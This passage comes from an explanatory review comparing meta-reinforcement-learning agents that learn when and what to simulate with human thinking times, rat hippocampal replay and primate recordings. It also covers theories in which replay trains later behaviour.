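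Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. The correlations below are averages over participants, given with their standard errors, so the shares are approximate.

| Predictor of human thinking time | Correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 0.272 ± 0.006 | 7.4% |
| Agent's probability of simulating | 0.186 ± 0.007 | 3.5% |
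| Agent's probability, with distance removed | 0.070 ± 0.006 | 0.5% |
| Agent's probability, with distance and step number removed | 0.027 ± 0.004 | 0.07% |

To remove the effect of distance, Jensen and colleagues grouped the squares by the number of steps to the goal and subtracted each group's average from the values in it, for both the person's thinking times and the agents' probability of simulating. Among equally distant squares, people still tended to think longer where the agents were more likely to simulate. The correlation of 0.070 is more than ten standard errors above zero, but it accounts for only about 0.5% of the remaining variance.

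The timing of single key presses is noisy, so no predictor could account for most of the variance. But on the same noisy data, distance to the goal accounts for about twice as much variance as the agent does. If the aim were only to predict people's pauses, counting the steps to the goal would work better than training the agent.

The agent can still help explain why people pause longer when far from the goal, whereas a distance count only describes the pattern. The agent was not fitted to human pauses, and it learned to simulate more at greater distances purely because doing so earned more reward. But many other theories would also predict longer pauses before longer routes, so a more specific test is whether the agent can predict differences in pauses between squares at the same distance. Its success there comes largely from the first move of a trial, when both people and agents tend to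 stop and work out a new route. Almost none of that success remains after also controlling for step number.

The size of the match also depends on a modelling choice. In the version of the agent where every imagined action takes 24 milliseconds, the overall correlation falls from 0.186 to 0.099. This is still well above chance, but the share of variance explained drops to about 1%.

The agent also predicted people's thinking times better than chance while they were still searching for the goal, with a correlation of 0.098. Both people and agents thought more as they explored more squares. In the agent, this happens because rollouts need an imagined goal, and its guess improves as it rules squares out. Jensen and colleagues suggest that people likewise plan more as the possible goals narrow. People might also slow down simply because they have more visited squares to remember and have to find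 a way back to the few they missed.

People played well straight after reading the instructions, whereas each agent needed millions of episodes to learn the task. Jensen and colleagues think that people already have a general planning procedure and only need to supply it with the new maze's structure, while the agent had to learn both the structure and how to use rollouts. The agent is therefore a better model of how a practised planner divides its time than of how a person learns to plan.

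The human data support the idea that people stop to think when it is most worthwhile, but only weakly support this agent as a model of when that is. They also don't show what people were doing during the pauses. Jensen and colleagues recorded key presses but not brain activity, so participants could have compared routes without using rollouts or replay.

### Rats in a maze with moving barriers

For evidence about replay itself, Jensen and colleagues used existing recordings from *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers* (Widloski and Foster, 2022). Widloski and Foster had trained rats in a 90-centimetre-square arena with nine wells in a 3 by 3 grid. On every other trial, chocolate milk was at the Home well, which stayed the same for the whole session. On the trials in between, the milk was at one of the other eight wells, chosen at random.

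Before each session, Widloski and Foster chose a new Home well and placed six barriers in a new combination of the 12 possible slots, which allows 924 layouts. The barriers were rows of thin transparent rods that the rats could see and smell through, so the arena looked much the same across sessions even though the routes had changed. Some rats went through more than 90 sessions.

The next well filled 5 to 15 seconds after the rats finished drinking. On random trials a light then came on at the correct well, but on Home trials there was no light and the rats had to remember where to go. They did remember, and visited the Home well more often than other wells before any milk arrived there.

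Widloski and Foster recorded from four rats and analysed replay in the three that had more than 100 place cells in every session. They counted as a replay any period of at least 100 milliseconds in which the rat was nearly still and the decoded position moved smoothly and far enough. They found about 150 replays per session.

Their main finding was that replays went around the barriers. They broke each replay into short steps and scored each step by whether it ran alongside a nearby barrier or into it. They then scored the same replays against the 923 layouts that were not in place that day. In 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, replays fitted the actual layout better than at least 95% of the alternatives. The fit appeared early in the session and extended about 18 centimetres from the barriers. A few replays passed through a barrier, perhaps because traces of earlier layouts remained in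 the connections between cells.

Place cells are hard to sample close to a barrier, which could create false gaps in the replayed paths. To check for this, Widloski and Foster measured how long activity took to get from one decoded position to another in all candidate events, including those they had not classified as replays. It took longer when a barrier stood between the two positions.

The place cells changed much less than the replays. A cell's map of the arena was stable in 58% of comparisons between neighbouring sessions, and the combined firing pattern at a given spot was stable in 87%. The hippocampus therefore seems to have kept much the same map while changing the routes that replays took through it. A world model should work roughly this way, because it has to register that a passage is closed without relearning where everything is.

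The replays were also related to what the rats did next. When a rat was drinking at a random well, its replays ended at Home more often than at other wells. If one of these replays ended at Home, the rat was more likely to go there within the first five seconds of the next trial. Replays also matched the path the rat was about to take more closely than the path it had just taken. This extended Pfeiffer and Foster's earlier finding from an arena without internal walls to a maze where the straight path to Home was often blocked.

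Widloski and Foster did not require a sharp-wave ripple when they looked for replays, because many of the sequences they found had no large ripple. They later reported in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (2025) that ripples accompany replay only when it depicts certain parts of the arena. Selecting events by their ripples would therefore give a somewhat different set of replays.

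### Comparing rat replays with rollouts

Jensen and colleagues reanalysed all 37 sessions from the three rats (17, 12 and 8 sessions each). They divided the arena into a 5 by 5 grid to make it more like the agent's maze. They counted a replay only if it began at the rat's true position and passed through at least three adjacent squares, so their results concern local forward replay. They used only the pauses before the rat began a new trial, and left out the first Home trial of each session, when the rat could not yet know where Home was.

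First, they tested whether replays avoided walls by comparing how often replayed steps crossed the real walls with how often they would have crossed walls in a rotated or reflected layout. Replays crossed the real walls less often (P < 0.001). This confirms Widloski and Foster's finding with a different measure, but it uses the same recordings, so it is not an independent replication. The result also does not require planning, since the replay model in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* adapts to changed barriers too.

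Before Home trials, replays passed through the Home well more often than through the other seven wells where the rat was not standing (P < 0.001). Before random trials, when the rat could not know which well would be next, replays passed through the well that was about to fill no more often than through the others. The agent's rollouts also favour the goal, because the agent draws them from a policy that tends to lead there.

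The most important comparison was between the replay and the rat's next move. Jensen and colleagues called a replay successful if it reached Home without crossing a wall. The rat's first step went in the same direction as the replay's first step with a probability of 0.622 after successful replays, compared with 0.403 in the comparison set (P < 0.001).

To build the comparison set, Jensen and colleagues treated each of the seven other wells in turn as the goal and took the replays that reached it, leaving out any that also reached Home. They did this, rather than use every replay that missed Home, so that the two sets would contain similar kinds of paths. A replay that reaches a well is usually longer and more orderly than one that doesn't. When they put the Home-reaching replays back into the comparison set, its figure rose to 0.433, still well below 0.622.

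In the same analysis, successful replays before random trials did not differ significantly from the comparison set (P = 0.129). Successful replays therefore predicted the next step only when the rat could have known they were successful. One would expect this if the rat evaluates each replay against a remembered goal and acts on the result.

### Did the replay change the rat's mind?

Successful replays would match the rat's first step even if replay had no influence on the rat. As in Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment, the rat may already have decided to go Home and merely be replaying that decision. The random trials don't rule this out, because on those trials the rat doesn't know where the milk will be and so can't have already decided to go there.

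Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They could not compare matched replays in a rat as they had compared matched rollouts in the agent, so they looked at series of replays during a single pause. If each replay improves the rat's policy and the improved policy generates the next replay, replays should become more successful while the rat sits still. If the rat is merely replaying a decision it has already made, they should not.

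They calculated how often the first, second and third replays succeeded in pauses with at least three replays. They divided each figure by the success rate for the other seven wells, so a value of 1 means Home was no more likely than any other well. They also corrected for how long the rat had been at the well and how soon it would leave, because earlier research had found that replay content changes with time.

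The excess of successful replays grew from the first replay to the second and again to the third. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the replays within each pause 10,000 times to estimate the P value, which is the chance of seeing at least as large an increase if the order made no difference. Compared with the first replay, the increase was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 for the second replay (P = 0.068), but it was for the third (P = 0.009), and would remain so after doubling the P value to allow for the two comparisons. There was no increase before random trials.

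This is the best evidence in the rat data that replay does more than reflect a decision, but it is fairly fragile because it depends on one clearly significant comparison in data pooled from three rats. Another possible explanation is that a successful replay ends the series.

Suppose that every replay has a 50% chance of success and that the rat always stops replaying after a success. A pause can then contain a third replay only if the first two failed. Among pauses with at least three replays, the success rate would be 0% for the first, 0% for the second and 50% for the third. The replays would seem to improve only because of which pauses were selected. A weaker tendency to stop after a success would produce a smaller apparent improvement.

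The agent does have this tendency, so Jensen and colleagues corrected for it. Each time the agent chose to simulate, they drew two rollouts from the same policy, gave one to the agent as usual, and used the other only to measure how good the policy was. Success still increased from one rollout to the next, so the improvement is real in the agent, but the same correction is impossible in rats.

Jensen and colleagues give two replies. The first is that the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway, so they had little reason to stop replaying once they had found a route. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't remove it, because the rats could leave the well whenever they liked and sometimes reached Home before the milk arrived.

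The other reply is that if rats do stop replaying after a success, this would suggest planning, since a planner needn't continue once it has a good route. This is partly right, but stopping would support a different claim from the one the analysis was meant to test, that each replay improves the next. A rat could also produce the pattern without planning if, for some other reason, its replays tend to run towards Home just before it leaves. Correcting for time until departure would remove some of this effect, but not necessarily all of it.

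Replay success could also rise before Home trials without any improvement in the policy. In *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025) found that replay content is strictly organised over several timescales and governed by self-avoidance, with replays avoiding the rat's previous path after it stops. Before a Home trial, the rat has just come from Home. If its early replays avoid that path, they will tend to miss Home, and later ones will reach it more often as the avoidance fades. Before a random trial, the next well has no fixed relation to the previous path, so avoidance should produce no rise, and Jensen and colleagues found none. Their correction for the time since arrival might account for this effect, but it assumes that success changes linearly with time, which would be a poor fit for a brief period of avoidance.

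Unlike the people and the agents, the rats did not spend longer at a well when the next goal was further away. This seems to count against the theory, under which an animal should simulate more when it has a longer route to work out. Jensen and colleagues attribute it to the design of the task. The rat had to drink its milk before moving on, and then had to wait for the next well to fill, so it could plan during this time without losing any reward. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that these recordings can't show whether rats replay when it is worth the time. To test that, researchers would need a task in which rats lose reward by waiting, and could then check whether the rats pause and replay more before long or unfamiliar routes.

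## A later agent that also learns what to simulate

The Jensen 2024 model learns when to simulate, but it can't choose what to simulate, because every imagined step comes from the policy it already has. A planner that could choose might do better, because it has more to gain from simulating a route it has never considered than one it already knows well. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can make this choice, the Chen 2026 model. Mattar worked on both models.

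### Paying for each computation

The agent is again a network of gated recurrent units that learns by meta-reinforcement learning. It can take physical actions, which change the world, and mental actions, which don't. A mental action sends a query to an *information generator*, a separate module that represents a memory or a world model. In Chen and colleagues' example, a person deciding whether to buy popcorn at the cinema might remember how it tasted last time, imagine the queue, or recall the price. The agent likewise picks one query at a time. The answer becomes part of the network's next input and changes its hidden state. The agent then sends another query or takes a physical action.

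This agent has no built-in rollouts. It can simulate a path only by learning to query one state after another. In the biological interpretation, the recurrent network again stands for the prefrontal cortex, and the generator for the hippocampus or another region, depending on the task.

The agent loses a small amount of reward with each query. This connects the model to *rational meta-reasoning*, a theory that treats choosing what to compute as a decision problem. The state is the reasoner's current beliefs, and the actions are computations that may change them. The reasoner should choose computations that maximise the reward from its eventual decision minus the reward lost in reaching it.

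Suppose an agent knows that option A is worth 3 points, while option B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. Without further thought, it should take A. If a query reveals what B is worth, the agent will switch to B half the time and get 3.5 points on average. The query is therefore worth 0.5 points, so the agent should make it if doing so takes 0.2 points off its score, but not if it takes off 0.6. If B were worth either 0 or 2, the query would be worth nothing, because the agent would take A either way.

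The training objective expresses the same trade-off:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\,U-\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{queries}} c_t\Big]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward from physical actions and $c_t$ is the penalty for a query. The Jensen 2024 model penalises thinking only through the time it takes, whereas in this model the modeller sets the penalty directly.

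Finding the best sequence of computations can take more computation than the original problem. Chen and colleagues note that one of the founders of rational meta-reasoning eventually abandoned it for this reason. Their agent avoids the calculation by learning from reward which queries tend to help. It also learns how an answer should change its hidden state, which the modeller had to specify in earlier models. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to control how long a fixed game-playing planner searches, but not what it searches. The network beat every constant search time in five games.

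### Choosing a snack

Chen and colleagues first tried the agent on a problem with a known near-optimal solution. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, had modelled two experiments in which people rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then made 100 choices between two or three of them while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In the model, looking at a snack gives one noisy sample of how much the person would enjoy it. Each sample carries a penalty, and moving to a different snack adds another.

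The agent had 48 units and faced the same problem. The snacks' true values had a standard deviation of about 4, and the noise in each sample had a standard deviation of 7, so one sample revealed little about a snack's value. The penalty was 0.005 for sampling the same snack again and 0.12 for sampling a different one.

Both people and agents tended to move to a snack they had looked at less. An efficient sampler would do this because it has the least information about that snack. But Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths warn that the pattern can arise mechanically, because the snack a person is looking at has usually had the most attention and can't be the target of the next move.

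Choices among three snacks provide better evidence. People first looked at the worst snack about as often as expected by chance, then quickly began to neglect it, and the agents did the same. Mechanical alternation would not produce this pattern, because a person or agent must form some estimate of the values before neglecting the worst snack.

The network's hidden state also contained what an optimal reasoner would need to know. Such a reasoner keeps an estimate $\mu$ of each snack's value and a precision $\lambda$, which is high when the estimate is reliable. After a sample $x$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, it updates the estimate by

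$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{1/\sigma^2}{\lambda+1/\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu)$$

and raises $\lambda$ by $1/\sigma^2$. With the numbers above, the first sample of a snack moves the estimate 28% of the way to the sampled value, and the tenth moves it only 8%. Chen and colleagues could read the estimates and precisions from the hidden state almost perfectly with a linear decoder. The hidden state also moved in smaller steps as samples accumulated, as the formula requires, although nobody had given the network the formula.

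### Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex

The orbitofrontal cortex is a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes, and many of its neurons signal the value of an option. In 2016, Rich and Wallis, two of Chen's co-authors, published recordings from this region in macaques choosing between two pictures associated with different rewards. Before the animals chose, the decoded activity switched back and forth between the values of the two pictures.

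The agent's hidden state switched in a similar way, but Chen and colleagues partly built this in. They set the penalty for moving to the other picture only slightly above the penalty for staying (0.1 against 0.07), to match the monkeys' rapid alternation. They also trained the agent's decoder to read the value of whichever picture the agent had just sampled, so the decoder's output was bound to switch when the agent switched pictures.

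How the number of switches depended on the pictures' values is more informative:

| Change in the number of switches for each step up in value | Macaques | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen picture | −0.21 | −0.62 |
| Unchosen picture | +0.32 | +0.18 |

In both the monkeys and the agents, there was less switching when the chosen picture was clearly better, and more before errors than before correct choices. The relative sizes of the value effects differed. The unchosen picture's value had the larger effect in the monkeys, while in the agents the chosen picture's value had more than three times the effect of the unchosen picture's. Many models in which close decisions take longer would also reproduce the directions of these effects.

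Chen and colleagues found a less obvious similarity between the agents and macaques in a second set of recordings, from an experiment in which the monkeys had to look directly at an option to evaluate it. Neural activity initially represented the value of the first option the monkey saw. When the monkey looked at the other option, the signal for the first value rotated to a new direction in the space of neural activity, and the second value appeared close to the first value's original direction. The agents' hidden states showed the same pattern. The researchers fixed the order of the agents' queries for this comparison, so it concerns how the network stores answers, not how it selects queries.

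### Searching a tree

To study planning over several steps, Chen and colleagues used a task from *Revealing human planning strategies with eye tracking* (Callaway, Yu and Mattar, 2024). Eleven states appear in a circle on a screen, and arrows connect them into a tree. Each state leads either to two others, its children, or to none. The player gains or loses 1, 2, 4 or 8 points at each state visited, and has 15 seconds to find and follow the path with the highest total. A state's points are visible only while the player looks at it, so gaze shows which state the player is considering. The tree and the points change on every trial. The analysis covered 2,585 trials from 28 people, who took a best path on 63% of the trials.

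When the agent queried a state, the generator returned the state's points, its children and its parent (the state one step back towards the start). The agent lost 0.24 points for each query. Once it switched from querying to moving, it could not query again.

People and agents both concentrated on states near the start and often went from a state to one of its children or to its sibling, the other child of the same parent. In the human data, 38% of gaze shifts went to a child, 17% to a sibling and 12% to a parent. People looked back to parents more often than chance, but the agents did not. The rules allowed the agents to query a parent again, so this is a difference in strategy.

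Chen and colleagues suggest that people were backtracking and that the agents could avoid this more often. Callaway, Yu and Mattar had proposed that people can't remember every state they still want to explore, so they look through the tree again to find their way. If so, the agents may have backtracked less simply because they had better memories.

Among unexamined states whose parent they had already examined, people and agents also preferred those with more points on the path leading to them. For each additional point, the probability of examining a state rose by about 0.4 percentage points in people and 0.9 in agents. This preference is weak, at least in people, for whom a 10-point advantage adds only about four percentage points.

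It is also unclear how far back along the path rewards influenced people's choices. In their own analysis of the task, Callaway, Yu and Mattar found that people were more likely to continue down a branch if the state they had just looked at had a high reward, but that the rewards before it had no effect. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result if people mostly react to the latest reward, because Chen and colleagues' path total includes that reward. In that case, the human data are weaker evidence that people add up rewards along a path.

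Chen and colleagues could also see how each answer changed the agent's preferences among moves. A standard planning algorithm would update the value of a parent state from the values of its two children:

$$Q(\text{parent})=r(\text{parent})+\max\big(Q(\text{child}_1),\,Q(\text{child}_2)\big)$$

A parent's value is its own points plus the higher of its children's values, because the player can choose the better child. Suppose the parent is worth 1 point, one child is known to be worth 2, and nothing lies beyond either child. The parent's value is then 3. If a query shows that the other child is worth 8, the parent's value rises to 9. If the other child is worth −4, the value stays at 3 because the player can avoid it.

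The agents learned something close to this rule. A good result raised the preference for the state itself and for its parent, mainly when that result was better than the sibling's. The preference for more distant ancestors changed one iteration later, and by less. But when both children were bad, the agents' preference for the parent didn't fall, although under the rule the parent's value should have. Chen and colleagues found that this optimism had little effect on behaviour. They have no matching measurement in people, so these results can't show that people update values the same way.

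### Stepping around a loop

The last comparison uses brain recordings from *Consolidation of Sequential Planning* (Vikbladh, Russek and Burgess, 2024). People memorised a one-way loop of nine objects, each with a colour and a category, such as a vehicle or an animal. They then received offers that named a starting object, a feature that earned points and a feature that ended the trip. Each object on the way earned 2 points if it had the first feature and lost 1 if it didn't. A trip past one matching object and three others therefore totals −1, so the person should refuse the offer. The screen didn't show the objects on the way, so people had to go through the loop in their heads.

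Meanwhile, the researchers recorded magnetic fields from the brain with magnetoencephalography (MEG). Suppose the loop contains objects B, C, D and E in that order. A person who starts at B and simulates each step will think of C one step later than a person who starts at C, and likewise for D and E. Brain activity in the two kinds of trial should therefore match best when one recording is shifted in time by a constant amount. Vikbladh and colleagues found this shift in people whose choices suggested step-by-step planning. They traced the signs of simulation to the front of the medial temporal lobe, the region that contains the hippocampus, and found stronger signs in the prefrontal cortex a week later.

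Chen and colleagues gave their agent nine mental actions, one for each object, and two physical actions, accept and reject. After training, it queried the next object in the loop 97% of the time. Its hidden states showed the same one-iteration shift as the human recordings. This shift adds little to the query result, because a network that receives the objects in loop order will almost inevitably have hidden states that follow that order.

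### How much the agent had to learn

Chen and colleagues gave the agent considerable help in finding this strategy by penalising queries about objects off the path during the first quarter of training. The penalty started at 0.1, five times the usual deduction for a query, and gradually fell to zero. Afterwards, the agent still limited its queries to objects on the path, as it should, since other queries reduce its reward and reveal nothing useful.

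Chen and colleagues also withheld the rules of each offer from the agent. People knew which feature earned points and which ended the trip, but the agent learned only whether the object it had just queried earned points or was the last one. There are 81 possible offers, and the agent trained on all of them, so with the rules as input it could have memorised 81 answers and skipped the simulation. Chen and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that the prefrontal cortex learns general rules and is not optimised for storing answers to particular problems. But the restriction forced the agent to query, so it learned what to query and when to stop, but did not discover that simulation is better than memorising. Ansari's agents without rollouts show how well a recurrent network can do when it can use stored answers.

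In the tree task, the agent could query a state only after querying its parent. It therefore had to search forwards from the start, as most models of human planning assume people do. Within that limit, it learned which branch to pursue, when to switch to another and when to act.

Chen and colleagues fixed the information generator in all three tasks by specifying what each query would return, whereas the Jensen 2024 model learns its own world model. The Chen 2026 model thus learns more than the Jensen model about controlling thought, but less about producing it. Chen and colleagues suggest training the controller and the generator together next.

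### Is looking a kind of thinking?

In the snack and tree tasks, the agent's queries correspond to people's looks at the screen. Chen and colleagues argue that a model of these looks is a model of thought, and not only of how people gather information. People recognise a familiar snack much faster than they choose one, so, they argue, the looks after recognition must accompany some internal evaluation. Earlier experiments also found similar patterns of gaze when the snacks had disappeared and people looked at where they had been. In the loop task and in Rich and Wallis's recordings, the agent's queries don't correspond to gaze.

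This answer works well for the snacks but less well for the tree. Chen and colleagues accept that information gathering matters substantially there, since people can't know a state's points without looking. They argue that the preference for promising branches would be hard to explain unless people were also adding up rewards. But that preference is small and may depend mostly on the latest reward. Callaway, Yu and Mattar had offered a different defence. They argued that everyday planning usually involves gathering information too, as when someone plans a route with a map. This makes the task a fair test of planning in general, but it doesn't make looking equivalent to internal simulation.

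The results suggest that a recurrent network can learn to control simulation, including its content, and that it then behaves like people in several respects. They don't include a comparison with recorded hippocampal replay. The MEG analysis comes closest, but it compares patterns of activity over the first three seconds of a trial, far longer than a typical replay, and doesn't decode a sequence of places. The agent's queries also may not resemble replay, because in the tree task they often jumped between siblings, while the usual methods for detecting replay are designed to find a continuous path.

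## The case that replay trains later behaviour instead of guiding the next choice

Jensen and colleagues treat replay during a pause as a simulation of the rat's next move. But rats often pause to eat, when they have just learned something about where the food is, so a pause is also a good time to update what they know. Replay might prepare a rat for choices it will face in an hour or a week and have no effect on the one it is about to make.

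*Awake replay*, a 2025 review, favours this view over a direct role in guiding behaviour. It proposes that replay in a waking animal helps the rest of the brain in two ways. In fictive learning, other regions learn from a replayed experience much as they would from a real one. In tagging, replay marks a memory so that sleep consolidates it first, making it more durable.

Supporters of this view disagree about what replay trains. Some think it updates stored values or policies, which is called background planning. Others think it keeps memories of places from fading. On either account, a rat could miss one replay before a choice and still choose just as well.

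### Which memory is worth replaying?

A 2018 theory formalizes the idea that replay updates stored values. It ranks memories by how much extra reward an agent can expect from replaying each one.

The agent stores an *action value* $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. This is the discounted reward it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. A memory consists of a state, an action, the reward $r$ that followed and the next state $s'$. When the agent replays the memory, it updates the stored value:

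$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Computer scientists call this step a backup because it passes information about reward back from a state to the one before it. The agent learns from real steps in the same way, so replay lets it learn more without moving.

One backup changes the policy in only one state. Its benefit is therefore the improvement each time the agent visits that state, multiplied by how often the agent will visit it:

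$$\text{Priority}(s,a)=\text{Gain}(s,a)\times\text{Need}(s)$$

*Gain* is the improvement per visit. It compares the policy after the backup with the policy before it, using the new values to score both:

$$\text{Gain}(s,a)=\sum_{a'}\big[\pi_{\text{new}}(a'\mid s)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a'\mid s)\big]\,Q_{\text{new}}(s,a')$$

*Need* is the number of visits the agent expects to make to the state, with later visits counting for less:

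$$\text{Need}(s)=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\,P(s_{t+i}=s)$$

Suppose a track has two squares, A and then B. Going right from A leads to B, and going right from B leads to food worth 1. Going left from either square ends the trip with nothing. The agent has so far chosen by coin toss. It has just found the food for the first time but hasn't yet updated anything, so all its stored values are still zero. It is about to start one more trip from A, with $\gamma=0.9$.

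If the agent replays "right from B", the value of that action rises from 0 to 1. The agent will then always go right from B, which earns it 1 per visit instead of 0.5, so the gain is 0.5. It has an even chance of reaching B on the next step, so the need is $0.5\times0.9=0.45$ and the priority is 0.225. Replaying "right from A" would achieve nothing yet, because it leads only to B, whose stored values are still zero, so the agent replays "right from B" first.

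After that, "right from A" is worth replaying. Its value would rise from 0 to 0.9, for a gain of $0.9-0.45=0.45$. The need is 1, because the agent is about to start from A, so the priority is 0.45. Replaying B again would have no gain. The agent has now replayed B and then A, the reverse of the order in which it walked. Each replay raised the expected reward for the next trip by exactly that replay's priority, first from 0.225 to 0.45 and then to 0.9.

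Forward replay arises when differences in need matter more than differences in gain. If the agent already tends to go right and is waiting to start from A, its need is 1 for A and about 0.9 for B. If the gain is 0.1 for both, the priorities are 0.1 and 0.09, so the agent replays A and then B. This order is useful only with an extra assumption, because a single backup at A uses only the value already stored at B. The assumption is that the agent can extend a replay by one more step and update every action along the path so far. The added step must be the action the agent currently thinks is best.

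The theory thus predicts reverse replay after a reward, when the agent has new information for updating the values of the squares that led there, and forward replay before departure, when it is about to cross the squares ahead. Simulated agents on a straight track showed both patterns, as did Diba and Buzsáki's rats. On the track and in a maze with obstacles, agents that replayed memories in order of priority learned faster than agents that replayed them at random or not at all.

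The definition of gain also implies that new information has value only if it improves the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent always takes the best action it knows, and thinks that going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0. If it learns that left is worth only 0.5, it will still go left, so the gain is zero. If it learns that left is worth −1, it will switch, for a gain of 1. If it learns instead that right is worth 3, it will also switch, for a gain of 2. An agent that sometimes chooses at random also gains a little from learning that its favourite action is even better than it thought, because it will then choose that action more reliably.

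On a track with only one route, a larger reward should therefore produce more reverse replay and a missing reward should produce less. Recordings from five rats showed this pattern, while the rate of forward replay hardly changed. If any surprise triggered replay, the missing reward should have produced more too. This is good evidence that reverse replay after a reward is related to learning, but for local forward replay, the theory and the planning interpretation make similar predictions.

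The theory describes which memories would be most useful to replay but, as its creators acknowledge, doesn't explain how a brain could find them. To calculate the gain from a backup, the agent must know how the backup will change its policy before carrying it out. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* avoids this calculation by selecting memories according to their strength and their similarity to the one just replayed. It also temporarily suppresses memories it has already replayed.

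The simulations also fix the number of replays at 20 before each run and 20 after it. The theory therefore ranks memories but doesn't explain when an animal should stop replaying and move, which the Jensen 2024 model learns.

### Rats that replay old goals

If replay guides the next choice, what a rat replays before choosing should be related to what it chooses. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*. Four rats worked in a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward at any time. On each trial, a rat collected a little food at a home port, held its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds, and then chose an arm.

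The rat had to search until it found the rewarded arm. That arm kept giving rewards until the rat had collected between 4 and 15, and then the reward moved to another arm without any signal. Gillespie and colleagues could therefore distinguish the arm the rat was about to visit from the arm it had just visited and from the previous goal, which was no longer rewarded. In most earlier tasks, rats kept returning to a few fixed reward sites, so past rewards and future choices were hard to tell apart.

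While the rats searched, about 20% of the arm replays before a choice depicted the previous goal, compared with the one in eight (12.5%) expected by chance. The arm a rat was about to choose appeared slightly more often than chance in two of the four rats, and the arm it had just left appeared less often than chance. The same pattern held after the rats had found the new goal and were returning to it reliably, when they still replayed the old goal more than any other single arm.

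Rats replayed the current goal more as they collected more rewards there, though the number of rewards accounted for only 1% to 3% of the variation between trials. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that this effect of past rewards could explain earlier evidence for planning. In Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment, the home well was both the rat's next destination and a place where it had repeatedly received chocolate milk, so replay of that well might have reflected the past rewards.

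Replay also did not predict whether a rat would choose correctly. Rats that knew the goal replayed it no less before going to the wrong arm than before going to the correct one. A statistical model performed at or near chance when it used the number of replays of each kind to tell correct trials from errors. Replaying the previous goal made a rat neither more nor less likely to go there. These results are harder for Jensen and colleagues to explain than a simple mismatch between replay and choice, because they expect a planner to ignore only the bad routes it has simulated. A replay of the current goal represents a good route, so the rat should tend to follow it.

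Comparing correct trials with errors can't rule out an effect of replay on choice. Gillespie and colleagues found more arm replays of all kinds before errors, and suggest that the rats may have been uncertain or distracted. The Jensen 2024 model also simulates more when its uncertainty is high, and uncertain agents make more mistakes. Replay could therefore be more frequent before errors even if it improves choices.

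The maze may also have given the rats little to plan. They knew it well, and each arm was a separate corridor, so a rat that remembered the goal arm had no route to work out. Gillespie and colleagues studied trained rats because they wanted to relate replay to reliable behaviour. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that rats regularly replay their options when choosing from memory, but weaker evidence against the idea that replay helps rats find a way around barriers.

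Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay maintains memories, especially of places that have often given reward and places the rat hasn't visited lately. The rats stopped favouring an old goal arm within a few trials but kept replaying it for at least two more complete rounds of searching and returning. This is hard to explain with the gain-and-need theory, because a replay has little gain once the rat has changed its behaviour. Protecting a valuable memory is a simpler explanation, though one could argue that the need remains because the arm may become the goal again.

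The preference for places not visited recently is more ambiguous, because it appeared while the rats were searching, when an arm they had not tried recently was also a sensible one to consider next.

Gillespie and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which rats chose between two paths and more often replayed the one they liked less. Replay had no trial-by-trial relation to the path a rat took. More frequent replay of the neglected path fits memory maintenance, since a rat has less need to replay a path it keeps using. It fits the gain-and-need theory less well, because rats seldom visit places they dislike. A planner might replay the worse path to reject it, but the lack of a trial-by-trial relation doesn't support this explanation. With only two familiar paths, though, the rats may not have needed to plan.

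*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* describes four rats in a maze with one safe arm and one arm where they received shocks. Nearly all their replays occurred at the main reward site, where the rats had to stay for 10 seconds after each trial. Only two rats replayed anything just before the choice point. One twice replayed a path up the shock arm and then chose the safe one. The other twice replayed the shock arm followed by the safe arm, but on trials where it had no choice. These cases resemble deliberation, but they are too rare for deliberation to have been the main function of replay in this task.

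### Replay and surprise

If replay trains stored values, it should concentrate on events the animal can learn from. Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, tested whether replay depends mainly on the reward itself or on the *reward-prediction error*, the difference between the reward and what the rat expected.

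Six rats visited a three-armed maze over 22 daily sessions. For the first 15 sessions, the arms gave sucrose on 75%, 50% and 25% of visits. Roscow and colleagues then changed the best and worst arms to 87.5% and 12.5%, and swapped these two probabilities for the last two sessions. A rat received nothing if it entered the same arm twice in a row.

This design separates reward from surprise. Suppose a reward counts as 1 and a rat has learned the probabilities. A reward in the 87.5% arm then produces a prediction error of 0.125, while the same reward in the 12.5% arm produces an error of 0.875.

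Roscow and colleagues fitted a learning algorithm to each rat's choices. The algorithm stored action values and updated them after every trial. In some versions, it also replayed between 1 and 100 past trials after each session, as a rat might during sleep. Replay improved the algorithm's predictions of the rats' choices if it favoured trials with large prediction errors, but not if it selected trials at random or favoured those with high expected reward.

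This suggests that the rats kept learning between sessions and learned most from surprising events. But Roscow and colleagues inferred the replay from behaviour, and any other process that gave extra weight to surprising events between sessions could produce a similar fit.

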